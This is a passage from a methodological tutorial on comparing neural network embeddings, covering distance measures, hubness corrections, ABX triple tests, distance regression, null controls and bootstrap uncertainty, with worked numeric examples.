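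The claim that colour is more prominent than shape is incomplete without the distance measure used. Bouhsine similarly points out that Euclidean distance assumes that all coordinates and vector lengths are meaningful, cosine assumes that only direction is, and Mahalanobis distance assumes a particular pattern of correlations.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), so a coordinate with very large values can outweigh hundreds of others. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel calculated these terms for 768-coordinate representations from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine between random tokens.

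A large coordinate does little harm if it is constant. The embeddings (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, and so would most other pairs, but the small differences between cosines would still reflect the other coordinates. A large coordinate that varies is worse, because it determines which pairs are close. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and recomputed them. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. These large coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, but this test does not measure how much the network relies on them.

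The problem persists in some newer models. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text models, including several with seven billion parameters. Parupudi scored each measure by its Spearman correlation with human labels, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical, and called a model crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine beat it by an average of 0.055 in the nine crowded models and 0.001 in the other ten.

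A model's training does not always predict whether it is crowded or well spread. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective and is crowded, while multilingual BERT was trained without one and is well spread. The largest coordinate's share of the variance is easy to calculate, and an experimenter should check it before relying on cosine.

Still, Parupudi evaluates distances by how well they match human judgments of meaning. An experimenter may instead want to know what affects the raw distance. If punctuation does, correcting the distance would hide this.

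### When the scale is arbitrary

For some networks, training leaves the relative size of the coordinates undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommender systems, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, Σxᵢyᵢ.

Suppose a user is at (2, 3) and two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 5 and −1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the films' first coordinate by 10 and divide the user's by 10, the user moves to (0.2, 3) and the films move to (10, 1) and (10, −1). The predictions are still 5 and −1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98. If we instead divide the films' first coordinate by 10 and multiply the user's by 10, the cosine is −0.98. If the training objective depends only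 on the predictions, all three solutions score the same on it.

Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models with one common form of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. With another form, which penalizes the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but didn't test any. There is good reason to expect them at least in networks whose units output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doubles the unit's coordinate in the embedding without changing the network's output.

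Bouhsine replies that the training is at fault, not cosine. CLIP and many sentence encoders scale their vectors to length 1 during training, so the objective depends on the angles between them. Scaling them only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already affected their directions. Bouhsine's proof overlooks a special case. Rescaling the coordinates can move two films from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which keeps both lengths at 1 and raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, though, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the conclusion holds in practice.

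The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training with cosine. For a matched-stimulus test, cosine is best justified at the output of a network trained with it. This argument doesn't extend to earlier layers.

### Remedies and their costs

*Centring* subtracts the average embedding from every embedding. This removes a large constant coordinate but leaves a large varying one. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring helped most of their models, but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. It can also replace one bias with another. In Liu and Shu's shortened comments, the average similarity in DeBERTa after centring was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

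Cosine distance can exaggerate tiny differences between centred embeddings. The centred embeddings (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart, but they point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible. Liu and Shu found that centring embeddings and then rescaling them to length 1 can reverse a real effect in an experiment on AI-assisted writing.

*Standardising* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful remedy in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings. Its drawback is that a coordinate containing mostly noise then counts as much as any other. It can also considerably change how the stimuli rank by similarity, and the size of the change depends on the stimuli. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports that, in the language model LLaMA2, the Spearman correlation between cosine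 similarities before and after standardising was 0.960 for natural English sentences and 0.650 for neutral ones.

Another remedy is to remove the dominant directions. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the crowded models, cosine's average correlation with human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely reduced the other measures' advantage over cosine, which is good evidence that the dominant directions were responsible for that advantage. In the well-spread models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information.

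*Rank-based comparison* replaces each number in an embedding with its rank among the others, so an enormous value counts only as the highest. It needs no reference collection, and in the crowded models it beat cosine by 0.053, nearly as much as the best alternative for each case did. However, it discards the size of the differences, so (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 200) become identical.

### Hubs and a score for artistic style

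Even when no single coordinate dominates, some embeddings are close to almost everything. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) studies the consequences for CSD, an image network trained to place works by the same artist close together. Researchers use the cosine similarity between its embeddings to score how faithfully a generated picture imitates an artist's style.

Frochte collected 1,799 artworks by 91 artists and calculated a *discrimination gap* for each artist. This is the median cosine between the artist's own works, minus the highest median cosine between those works and any other artist's. Delacroix's works were typically closer to Goya's (median cosine 0.455) than to each other (0.372), which gives a gap of −0.083.

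The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Frochte then bootstrapped each artist's works, resampling with replacement, to see how much the gaps varied. The number of negative gaps was fairly stable, at 21.9 on average, but the 95% interval lay entirely below zero for only two artists, Delacroix and Kawanabe Kyōsai. The study is therefore much better evidence that the problem is common than that it affects any particular artist. The count itself may be somewhat too high, because the highest of 90 noisy medians tends to be an overestimate.

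The artworks are also not matched for subject. Levitan's gap was negative because of Shishkin, and both painted Russian forests, so the network may be responding to the trees as much as to the brushwork.

Researchers usually average a picture's cosine with all of an artist's works. This reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. Many of those 15 involved *hubs*, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Goya's works form the densest cluster in the collection, with a median cosine of 0.780, and Goya was the closest other artist to Delacroix, Doré and Aublet. Without Goya, Delacroix's gap would be positive.

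Frochte corrected for hubs with *cross-domain similarity local scaling* (CSLS), a method from machine translation. For two embeddings:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between *x* and its nearest neighbours. Frochte used 15 neighbours. Suppose X has a cosine of 0.40 with A, which is by the same artist, and 0.45 with B, which is by another. B is in a dense region, so its r is 0.75, while X and A each have an r of 0.45. CSLS gives 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.10 for A and 0.90 − 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30 for B, so A is now closer to X than B is.

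With this correction, only 4 of the 15 negative gaps remained. The count also fell from 16 to 1 in CLIP and from 38 to 19 in DINOv2. Centring made CSD slightly better at telling same-artist pairs from different-artist pairs, and whitening made it slightly worse. Centring did not change the number of negative gaps. The drawback of CSLS is that every score depends on the rest of the collection, so adding pictures can change the similarity of two that were already there.

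### Why comparisons are safer than scores

A single similarity score is hard to interpret even without hubs. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six text models with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 in one model and 0.189 in another, yet the models ranked the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations with the ratings between 0.813 and 0.864.

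A comparison within a triple depends only on whether X is closer to A or to B. If a model compresses all its cosines into the range from 0.7 to 1 but keeps their order, the result doesn't change. A dense region around X doesn't change it either, since r(X) lowers both CSLS scores equally. But r(A) and r(B) can differ, so A or B can still be ranked closer just because it is a hub. Rescaling the coordinates can also reverse the result, so triples still require choosing a distance.

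If the question is about an application, the experimenter should use the application's own layer, vector and distance. For a search engine that ranks pictures by cosine, the experimenter should use cosine even if one coordinate dominates the result, because that coordinate affects the search results too.

For a question about the network in general, it is better to report several distances, such as Euclidean, cosine, standardised and rank-based. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) supports this indirectly. It tested 24 measures of the similarity between whole sets of embeddings, and none was best in every test. One popular measure came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Two others that differed only in how they prepared the embeddings gave substantially different results.

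The experimenter should decide which layers, ways of combining vectors and distances to use before seeing any results. Twelve layers, two ways of combining vectors and four distances allow 96 versions of the same test, and one of them may well give the hoped-for answer by chance. If the distances give different answers, as they do for the four drawings, the experimenter should report that as part of the result.

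## Scoring separation with pairs and triples

Once the experimenter has chosen a layer, a vector and a distance formula, they can compute a distance for every pair of stimuli. The 10,000 pictures in fruit-SALAD form almost 50 million pairs, so the experimenter has to summarize the distances with a few scores.

The simplest score is the mean distance over minimal pairs, which is 3 for colour and 1 for shape in the four drawings. It doesn't measure the spread among instances of the same combination, such as several drawings of a red circle.

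Two networks whose embeddings are single numbers can show why the spread matters. In both, red circles follow a bell curve centered at 0 and red squares follow one centered at 1. The standard deviation of each curve is 0.25 in the tight network and 1 in the loose one.

| | Tight network | Loose network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between a red circle and a red square | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Mean distance between two red circles | 0.28 | 1.13 |
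| Chance that a red circle is closer to another red circle than to a red square | 95% | 58% |

The loose network has the larger mean distance between circles and squares, although it is much worse at separating them. Scattered points tend to lie further from each other, so noise raises the mean even when the centres don't move.

With squared distances, we can subtract out the spread among stimuli of the same kind. The mean squared distance between circles and squares is 1.125 in the tight network and 3 in the loose one. Between two red circles, it is 0.125 in the tight network and 2 in the loose one. Subtracting the second distance from the first leaves 1 for both networks, which is the squared distance between the centres of the two shapes. This correctly measures how far shape moves the embedding, but it still doesn't show that the shapes overlap heavily in the loose network.

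### The ABX score

The percentages in the table are ABX scores. Poli and colleagues define the score for a *cell*, a set of triples that agree in everything the test controls. For example, all the recordings of "bag" and "beg" by one speaker form a cell. Write *a*, *b* and *x* for the three stimuli in a triple, where *a* shares the tested attribute with *x* and *b* does not. Then:

score of a cell = (number of triples with d(a, x) < d(b, x) + ½ × number of triples with d(a, x) = d(b, x)) / number of triples

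The error rate is 1 minus this score.

Ties count as one half so that a network that gives every input the same embedding, and therefore ties on every triple, scores at chance (50%). It would score 0% if ties counted as failures and 100% if they counted as successes. Ties are common when researchers replace the embeddings with symbols from a small inventory, as they often do with speech.

A success counts the same whether *a* is closer by 0.01 or by 100, so the score hides how narrow a success was.

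The score can also depend on which value *x* has. Suppose a network places two circles at −2 and 2 and two squares at 0 and 0.1. When *x* is a circle, the other circle is 4 away and the squares are only about 2 away, so the score is 0%. When *x* is a square, the score is 100%. The average is 50%, which looks like chance, even though both squares lie between the circles. Poli and colleagues average the two directions when they compare pairs of phonemes. An experimenter should look at each direction before averaging, because a large gap between them suggests that one group is more spread out than the other.

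### The roles of the other attributes

A triple usually involves more attributes than the one under test. Poli and colleagues give each attribute in a test one of three roles:

- The test is *ON* an attribute if A and X share its value and B has a different one.
- It is *BY* an attribute if A, B and X all share its value.
- It is *ACROSS* an attribute if A and B share its value and X has a different one.

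In their fruit example, these triples would be valid for the four tests they list:

| Test | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON fruit | Small red apple | Large green pear | Large green apple |
| ON colour | Small green pear | Large red apple | Large green apple |
| ON fruit, BY colour | Small green apple | Large green pear | Large green apple |
| ON fruit, BY colour, ACROSS size | Small green apple | Small green pear | Large green apple |

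An attribute without a role can take any value. In the first row, the pear matches X in colour and size while the apple matches it only in kind, so a network could fail this triple even if it separates apples from pears. In another valid triple for the same test, the apple could match X in colour and size as well, and the pear in neither. A test with only an ON attribute includes both kinds of triple, so its score depends on how often each occurs in the collection.

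In the last row, A and B are equally unlike X in size, so size can't favour either candidate. The test therefore shows whether X's kind of fruit still matters when X comes from a different size group.

For speech, the usual test is ON the phoneme and BY its context, the sounds before and after it. The speaker can be either a BY or an ACROSS attribute. Riad, Dancette and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling strategies in Siamese Networks for unsupervised speech representation learning*, used both versions with sequences such as "beg" and "bag", which differ only in the middle sound. In the within-speaker version, one person says A, B and X. In the across-speaker version, a different person says X, as in the trials of Schatz and colleagues. With standard acoustic features, the error rate for English was 15.6% within speakers and 28.1% across them.

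### The order of averaging

One of Poli and colleagues' example tasks has 117,927 cells, and the experimenter has to combine their scores. Weighting every triple equally favours common words heavily, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of recordings. Ten recordings each of "beg" and "bag" give 900 triples in which X is "beg" (ten choices of X, nine of A and ten of B), while twenty recordings of each give 7,600.

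The alternative is to average in stages, but then the order of the stages can change the final score. Suppose one speaker recorded "beg/bag", "bet/bat" and "pet/pat", with 1,000 triples and a score of 90% for each pair. Another speaker recorded only "beg/bag", with 100 triples and a score of 50%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight every triple equally | (3,000 × 90% + 100 × 50%) / 3,100 | 89% |
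| Average over contexts, then speakers | (90% + 50%) / 2 | 70% |
| Average over speakers, then contexts | (70% + 90% + 90%) / 3 | 83% |

Averaging over contexts first gives both speakers the same weight. Averaging over speakers first gives the three contexts the same weight, so the weaker speaker affects only one of them. Poli and colleagues say phoneme scores are usually averaged over contexts, then speakers, then phonemes. Riad and colleagues averaged their across-speaker scores over pairs of speakers, then contexts, then pairs of sounds. Neither order is wrong, but two papers that use different orders can report different scores for the same distances. In a complete crossed set with cells of equal size, every order gives the same result, which is another reason to build one.

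### Three scores for shape

The four drawings show how much the roles matter. We take the red circle as X and test shape. The four points are symmetric, so any other drawing would give the same distances. We assume for now that all instances of a combination have the same embedding.

| Triple | A | B | d(A, X) | d(B, X) | Score for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BY colour | Another red circle | Red square | 0 | 1 | 100% |
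| ACROSS colour | Blue circle | Blue square | 3 | 3.16 | 100% |
| Conflict | Blue circle | Red square | 3 | 1 | 0% |

The network separates shapes when colour is held fixed. It also separates them across colours, but by a margin of only 0.16. In the *conflict triple*, where A shares X's shape and B shares X's colour, X's representation is much closer to B's than to A's. Reporting any one of these scores as "the shape score" would mislead readers about the network.

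The ACROSS margin is narrow because colour has a large effect. If changing colour moves the embedding by *c* and changing shape moves it by *s* at right angles to that, the two distances are *c* and √(c² + s²). When *c* is much larger than *s*, they differ by about s²/2c. If *c* were 30 instead of 3, the margin would shrink from 0.16 to 0.017, even though the effect of shape would be the same.

Ordinary variation between instances can easily erase such a margin. Suppose that the instances of each drawing scatter around its point, following a bell curve with the same standard deviation in both coordinates:

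| Standard deviation | BY colour | ACROSS colour | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 64% | Below 1% |

A low ACROSS score can therefore mean that shape has little effect or that colour has a very large one. If the BY score is also near 50%, shape probably has little effect. If the BY score is 88%, as in the last row, shape has an effect, but the change of colour is masking it.

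A test of shape that ignored colour would add a fourth kind of triple to the three, in which A is another red circle and B is a blue square. If red and blue are equally common, each kind makes up a quarter of the triples, and the score without noise is 75%. In a collection of only red circles and blue squares, every triple is of the fourth kind, so a network that registered only colour would score 100% for shape.

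### Why conflict triples force a choice

Colour also passes its ACROSS test, by 1 against 3.16. Both attributes pass because √(c² + s²) is larger than both *c* and *s*, however unequal they are. High ACROSS scores for colour and shape can therefore occur whichever attribute is more prominent.

A conflict triple compares *c* with *s* directly. Swapping A and B turns a conflict test for shape into one for colour, so the two scores always add up to 100%. None of the three roles produces conflict triples, because BY and ACROSS both require A and B to share the other attribute's value. The experimenter has to pick them separately.

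In fruit-SALAD, X could be a watercolour apple, A a cubist apple and B a watercolour banana. X can have any of 100 combinations of style and fruit, each with nine other styles for A and nine other fruits for B, which makes 8,100 kinds of triple. With 100 pictures of each combination, there are 8.1 billion triples. Choosing ten pictures at random for each position would reduce this to 8.1 million and keep all the kinds equally frequent.

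A conflict score can be near 50% because the attributes have equally strong effects, as colour and shape do under the Mahalanobis distance, or because neither has any effect and noise determines the result of every triple. The BY scores distinguish these cases, since they are high if both attributes matter and near 50% if neither does.

The result also depends on which values the experimenter compares. Suppose the set included an orange circle at (0.5, 0). With the red circle as X, the orange circle is 0.5 away and the red square is still 1 away, so shape is now more prominent than colour. The claim "colour is more prominent than shape" therefore holds in this network for red and blue but not for red and orange. There is no neutral way to match the size of a colour difference to that of a shape difference, so the claim needs to name the values compared, or at least their range.

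### Predicting distances from many attributes

Triples become unwieldy when stimuli have many attributes. Twelve attributes form 66 pairs, each needing its own conflict test, and a BY test that fixes the other eleven attributes leaves few usable triples. Regression on distances handles all the attributes together by predicting the distance between two stimuli from the attributes in which they differ.

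For the four drawings, let Δ be 1 for an attribute that differs and 0 for one that doesn't:

d² ≈ w_colour × Δ_colour + w_shape × Δ_shape

The squared distances are 9 for a change of colour, 1 for a change of shape and 10 for both, so weights of 9 and 1 reproduce them exactly. The distances are squared because the squared lengths of two shifts at right angles add up. Adding the unsquared lengths, 3 and 1, would give 4 instead of the actual distance of 3.16.

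Regression can't estimate separate weights for two attributes that always vary together in the stimulus set. If all the drawings are red circles and blue squares, every circle differs from every square in both color and shape, at a squared distance of 10. Weights of 9 and 1 fit this distance perfectly, but so do weights of 1 and 9.

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, developed a general form of this regression. A *metric-learning encoding model*, or MLEM, predicts:

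d² ≈ ΔᵀWΔ

Here Δ is the list of zeros and ones for all the attributes, and W is a table of weights. The weights on its diagonal are for single attributes, and the others are for *interactions*, meaning pairs of attributes that change together. W must be positive semidefinite so that no predicted squared distance is negative. In their analysis of BERT, they set the interactions to zero, so each attribute had one weight of at least 0. They chose the weights that minimized the squared errors, with a penalty for large weights.

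The weights depend on the units of the attributes, so they don't rank the attributes. For example, sentences can differ in the frequency of a word as well as in yes-or-no attributes such as tense. Multiplying all the frequencies by 100 would divide the weight for frequency by 10,000 without changing any prediction.

MLEMs therefore use *permutation importance*. The experimenter fits the model on some of the sentences and measures how accurately it predicts distances between others. The experimenter then shuffles the values of one attribute, such as tense, among those other sentences and measures again. The attribute's importance is the drop in accuracy. If two attributes are correlated, plain shuffling creates combinations that never occur in the data, which can make an irrelevant attribute appear important. Jalouzot and colleagues used a conditional version, which shuffles only the part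 of an attribute that can't be predicted from the other attributes.

### The order of attributes in BERT

Jalouzot and colleagues applied this to BERT, a 12-layer language network. They represented each sentence by the vector at the marker that starts BERT's input. One of their four datasets has 522 sentences of two or three words, with nine attributes.

In this dataset, clause type was the most important attribute in every layer, as in "He smiles" against "Who smiles?". Subject type came next ("He smiles" against "The boy smiles"), then tense, then the person of the subject ("He smiles" against "I smile"). The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the importance of person was statistically significant only from layer 7 on. The same overall order appeared in 25 other BERT networks with different random starting weights. In untrained BERT, the importances hardly changed from layer to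 layer, so the changes across layers come from training.

Clause type ranks first, but its ranking is harder to interpret. A question also has a question mark and a word such as "who", and if the three always occur together, the regression can't separate the effects of the question mark and the word from that of clause type. Part of clause type's importance may come from the punctuation.

A set of 7,680 longer sentences makes a better case, because it includes pairs such as these:

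- The woman who sees the girl likes the queen.
- The woman sees the girl who likes the queen.

The two sentences contain the same words, but the clause beginning with "who" describes the woman in one and the girl in the other. Linguists call the noun that the clause describes its attachment site. In a shorter paper with the same title, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) report that the attachment site's importance was negligible in BERT's early layers, rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5 and stayed high in the middle layers. At layer 7 it was the second most important attribute, after the number of the subject (singular or plural). Probes recovered the top attributes almost perfectly at every layer, so their accuracy didn't reflect this change.

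At layer 7, the sentences form nested clusters, divided first by the number of the subject, then by attachment site and then by verb. Jalouzot and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchical organization. I would read less into it, because unequal shifts are enough to produce such a pattern. The four drawings cluster by colour and then by shape only because the colour shift, 3, is larger than the shape shift, 1.

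### What interactions add

In the model without interactions, a change of tense adds the same amount to the squared distance whatever else changes. This assumption can fail, as in an invented network that represents the colour of circles but not of squares. The blue square then moves from (3, 1) to (0, 1), where the red square is, and the other three drawings stay where they were.

| What differs | Squared distances | Mean |
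|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 9 and 0 | 4.5 |
| Shape only | 1 and 10 | 5.5 |
| Both | 1 and 10 | 5.5 |

If the effects added up, the last mean would be 4.5 + 5.5 = 10. An interaction term of −4.5 for pairs that differ in both attributes lowers this to 5.5. If the interaction is clearly non-zero, the effect of colour may depend on whether the other attribute also differs.

The term doesn't show where the problem lies, though. The model still predicts 4.5 for both the two circles, whose squared distance is 9, and the two squares, whose squared distance is 0, because its input includes whether the colours differ but not which shape has them. To find the cause, the experimenter has to average the distances of the minimal pairs separately for each shape.

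*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) included interactions when comparing 43 language models. They used sentences like the two about the woman, the girl and the queen, with 12 nearly uncorrelated attributes. They took each sentence's embedding at the final full stop. They also tried joining the embeddings of all the words into one long vector, but the distances then mostly reflected which words were present.

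They also fitted W differently, by maximizing the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. This correlation depends only on the order of the distances, which suits networks whose scales are arbitrary. This is another reason not to read the weights directly, since for the four drawings, weights of 9 and 1 and weights of 2 and 1 both put the distances in the right order.

Importance is measured as a drop in correlation, so it can be compared between models. The importances at each layer form a profile of the model. These profiles were most similar among models from the same family or with similar release dates, while the type of architecture made little difference.

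The regression's overall fit also matters. The correlation was about 0.2 in the first and last layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones. At 0.2, the 12 attributes explain very little of the order of the distances, so ranking them is of little use for finding out what the layer's distances mostly reflect. The rest could come from an unlisted attribute or from variation between sentences that share all 12 values. An ABX test on the same embeddings would show whether an attribute is separated despite that variation.

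### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How far does a change in the attribute move the embedding? | Mean distance over minimal pairs, next to the mean distance between instances of one combination |
| Does the attribute move the embedding in a consistent direction? | Cosine between the shifts of different minimal pairs |
| Is the attribute separated when the other attributes match? | ABX ON the attribute, BY the others |
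| Is it still separated when X differs from both A and B in another attribute? | ABX ON the attribute, ACROSS the other |
| Which of two attributes is more prominent? | Conflict triples, with the BY score of each attribute |
| How do many attributes rank? | Regression on distances, with permutation importance and the overall fit |
| Does the effect of one attribute depend on another? | Interaction weights, then mean distances for each value of the other attribute |

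## Chance levels, controls and uncertainty

Suppose a network scores 58% in an ABX test for shape, where guessing gives 50%. The experimenter has to check whether the extra eight points come from an error in the program, from differences between circles and squares that even an untrained network would preserve, or from the particular drawings in the set.

### Null sets

In a *null set*, the tested attribute has the same value in all three stimuli. For a test of shape, A, B and X could be three different red circles. Neither A nor B matches X better in shape, so the score should be 50%.

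If the program tests every possible triple, the score is exactly 50% for any network. Each triple has a partner in which A and B are swapped, and one succeeds when the other fails. Any other score means the code is wrong. For example, if there are ten red circles and the program sometimes picks the same one as both A and X, one triple in ten succeeds automatically and the score rises to 55%.

A null set can also detect a leak if it copies the structure of the real test. Suppose that A and X in a speech test usually come from the same recording session and B from another. The experimenter can build triples with the same session pattern in which all three recordings are "ba". A score of 60% on these triples would show that session differences alone can raise the score above the 50% chance level.

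To see how far a score can stray from 50% by chance, the experimenter can shuffle the labels "circle" and "square" among the drawings and run the test again, many times. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) lists this among the common tests for tables of distances. With *B* shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

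If none of 999 shuffles reaches 58%, *p* is 0.001.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A score above 50% doesn't show that the network learned anything, because random weights preserve many differences between inputs. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix with *k* rows, whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. On average, the squared distance between two outputs equals the squared distance between their inputs, and with 512 rows the typical error is about 6%. If circles are closer to other circles than to squares in pixel space, they will usually stay closer after such a layer.

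*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) tested whether probes could detect aspiration, the puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not in "spin". Probes on the speech network HuBERT with random weights did better than chance, but worse than probes on the trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a test by applying the formula above to random networks instead of shuffles. In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's embeddings. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "great" and "awful" probably explain much of this, since even random layers preserve differences between words.

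A second baseline is the raw input, such as pixels for images or standard acoustic features for speech. The two baselines can give different results, as they did in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026), which reanalysed experiments by Lewis and Frank on how adults extend new words. Participants saw an invented word with one or three pictures, such as three Dalmatians, and then chose which of 24 other pictures the word also applied to.

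Vera measured the cosine distance between each of these pictures and the average embedding of the teaching pictures. The question was whether people chose distant pictures less often. These are some of the results for the eight test pictures from the same broad category as the teaching pictures, such as animals:

| Representation | Change in log odds per standard deviation of distance | Odds of choosing the picture multiplied by |
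|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, the steepest of eight trained networks | −4.30 | 0.01 |
| Untrained ResNet-50 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| CVCL, trained on video from a child's head camera | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| MAE, the shallowest of the eight | −0.20 | 0.82 |
| Raw pixels | +0.12 | 1.13 |

The untrained network predicted people's choices, so Vera concludes that the association can't be due only to what the networks learned. A pixel-based control alone would not have shown this. Training probably strengthens the association, since only two of the eight trained networks had shallower slopes than the untrained one. This ranking is approximate because each slope is scaled by the standard deviation of that network's own distances.

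A third baseline is a network trained on a different kind of data. In *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) trained versions of the network wav2vec 2.0 on 600 hours of either speech or other sounds, and left one version untrained. The untrained version and the one trained on other sounds had the lowest ABX accuracy for speech sounds. This suggests that the speech-trained versions did better because they were trained on speech, not just on sound.

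These baselines help identify what caused a score. If a trained network scores 80% at separating shapes and an untrained one scores 78%, the trained network still separates shapes, but the experimenter can't attribute much of its score to training.

### A million triples from 200 pictures

The 100 watercolour apples and 100 watercolour bananas in fruit-SALAD form 100 × 99 × 100 = 990,000 triples with an apple as X. These triples are far from independent. Each apple appears in 19,800 of them, so one odd-looking apple can turn thousands of successes into failures.

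The loose network described earlier has an expected score of 58%. If the 990,000 triples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.1 percentage points. But the score has a standard deviation of about 3 points across fresh samples of 100 circles and 100 squares, so the interval should be about ±6 points. The 990,000 triples give about as much precision as 290 independent ones.

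Vera's study includes 172,800 decisions, but the order of the teaching trials varied only between its 12 experiments. In a model that treated the decisions as independent, order changed the effect of distance (*p* < 0.001). A comparison between the 12 experiments was inconclusive, with a difference in slope of 0.020 and a 95% interval from −0.205 to 0.274.

### Resampling the right things

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a score would vary with new stimuli by resampling the ones in the set. For the apples and bananas:

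1. Draw 100 apples and 100 bananas at random from the set, with replacement, so that some pictures appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Form the triples from these pictures, leaving out any in which A and X are copies of the same picture.
3. Compute the score.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The program can look up the distances in the original table, so the network doesn't have to run again.

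Leaving out the copies matters most in small sets. With ten pictures of each fruit, A and X would otherwise be the same picture in a tenth of the resampled triples, which would succeed automatically and raise a score of 58% to about 62%. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) likewise excludes each stimulus's distance to itself. An ACROSS test avoids the problem because A and X always differ in the ACROSS attribute.

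Resampling pictures shows how the score might change with new pictures of apples and bananas. A claim about fruit in general requires resampling the fruits, along with all their pictures. If the program draws apples twice, it must not treat the two copies as different fruits. The same applies to speakers and sentence templates. For example, *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke, 2026) used 2,221 recordings from 1,354 speakers and resampled the speakers, keeping each speaker's recordings together.

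Schütt and colleagues simulated brain-imaging studies to measure how often tests find false differences between models when they account for variation between participants but not between stimuli. They created pairs of models that performed equally well on 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller sample. The tests should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but the rate rose with the number of participants, reaching 60% with 40. Adding participants made the average for the sampled stimuli more precise, but didn't reduce the error from using so few stimuli.

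An experimenter may want to generalise to new speakers and new syllables together. Resampling both at once overstates the variance, because it counts the variation specific to each combination of speaker and syllable three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by also resampling each one separately:

variance = 2 × (variance from speakers + variance from syllables) − variance from both

Resampling can't make up for having very few values of an attribute. In the simulations, the estimates for new stimuli were accurate with about 40 or more stimuli and too conservative with fewer. With only red and blue, half the resamples would contain a single colour, so the experimenter should limit the claim to those two colours.

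To compare two networks, the experimenter should score both on the same resampled stimuli and compute the difference between their scores for each resample. A resample with unusually hard pictures then lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026) resamples participants this way in a study of lung disease, and notes that subtracting two separate intervals would greatly overstate the uncertainty.

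### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is an alternative to the bootstrap. It estimates the effect of interest together with random offsets for each speaker, word or picture, so that repeated uses of one picture don't count as independent evidence.

Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021), in *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, fitted such models to ABX error rates. They trained networks on different mixtures of Japanese and English speech and tested them on English word pairs such as "rock" and "lock". The error rate was 25.5% for networks trained only on Japanese and 18.6% when a tenth of the training speech was English. Most differences between mixtures were significant, but the half-English mixture did not differ significantly from the three-quarters-Japanese mixture or from English alone.

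The networks for each mixture were trained on two samples of speech. A claim about the effect of a kind of training requires several networks, because another training run would produce a different network, but a claim about one published network requires only that network.

The results depend on which random effects the model includes. Vera's main analysis assumed that distance has the same effect for every picture, and the slope for the image network DINOv2-small was −3.16, with a 95% interval from −3.30 to −3.02. When Vera let the effect vary from picture to picture, the slope was −2.79 and the interval widened to between −5.88 and 0.30.

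### Many layers and scores near 100%

The best of many measured scores is usually higher than its true value. Suppose 12 layers all have a true score of 50%, and each measured score varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 12 will be about 55% on average. Scores from real layers are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

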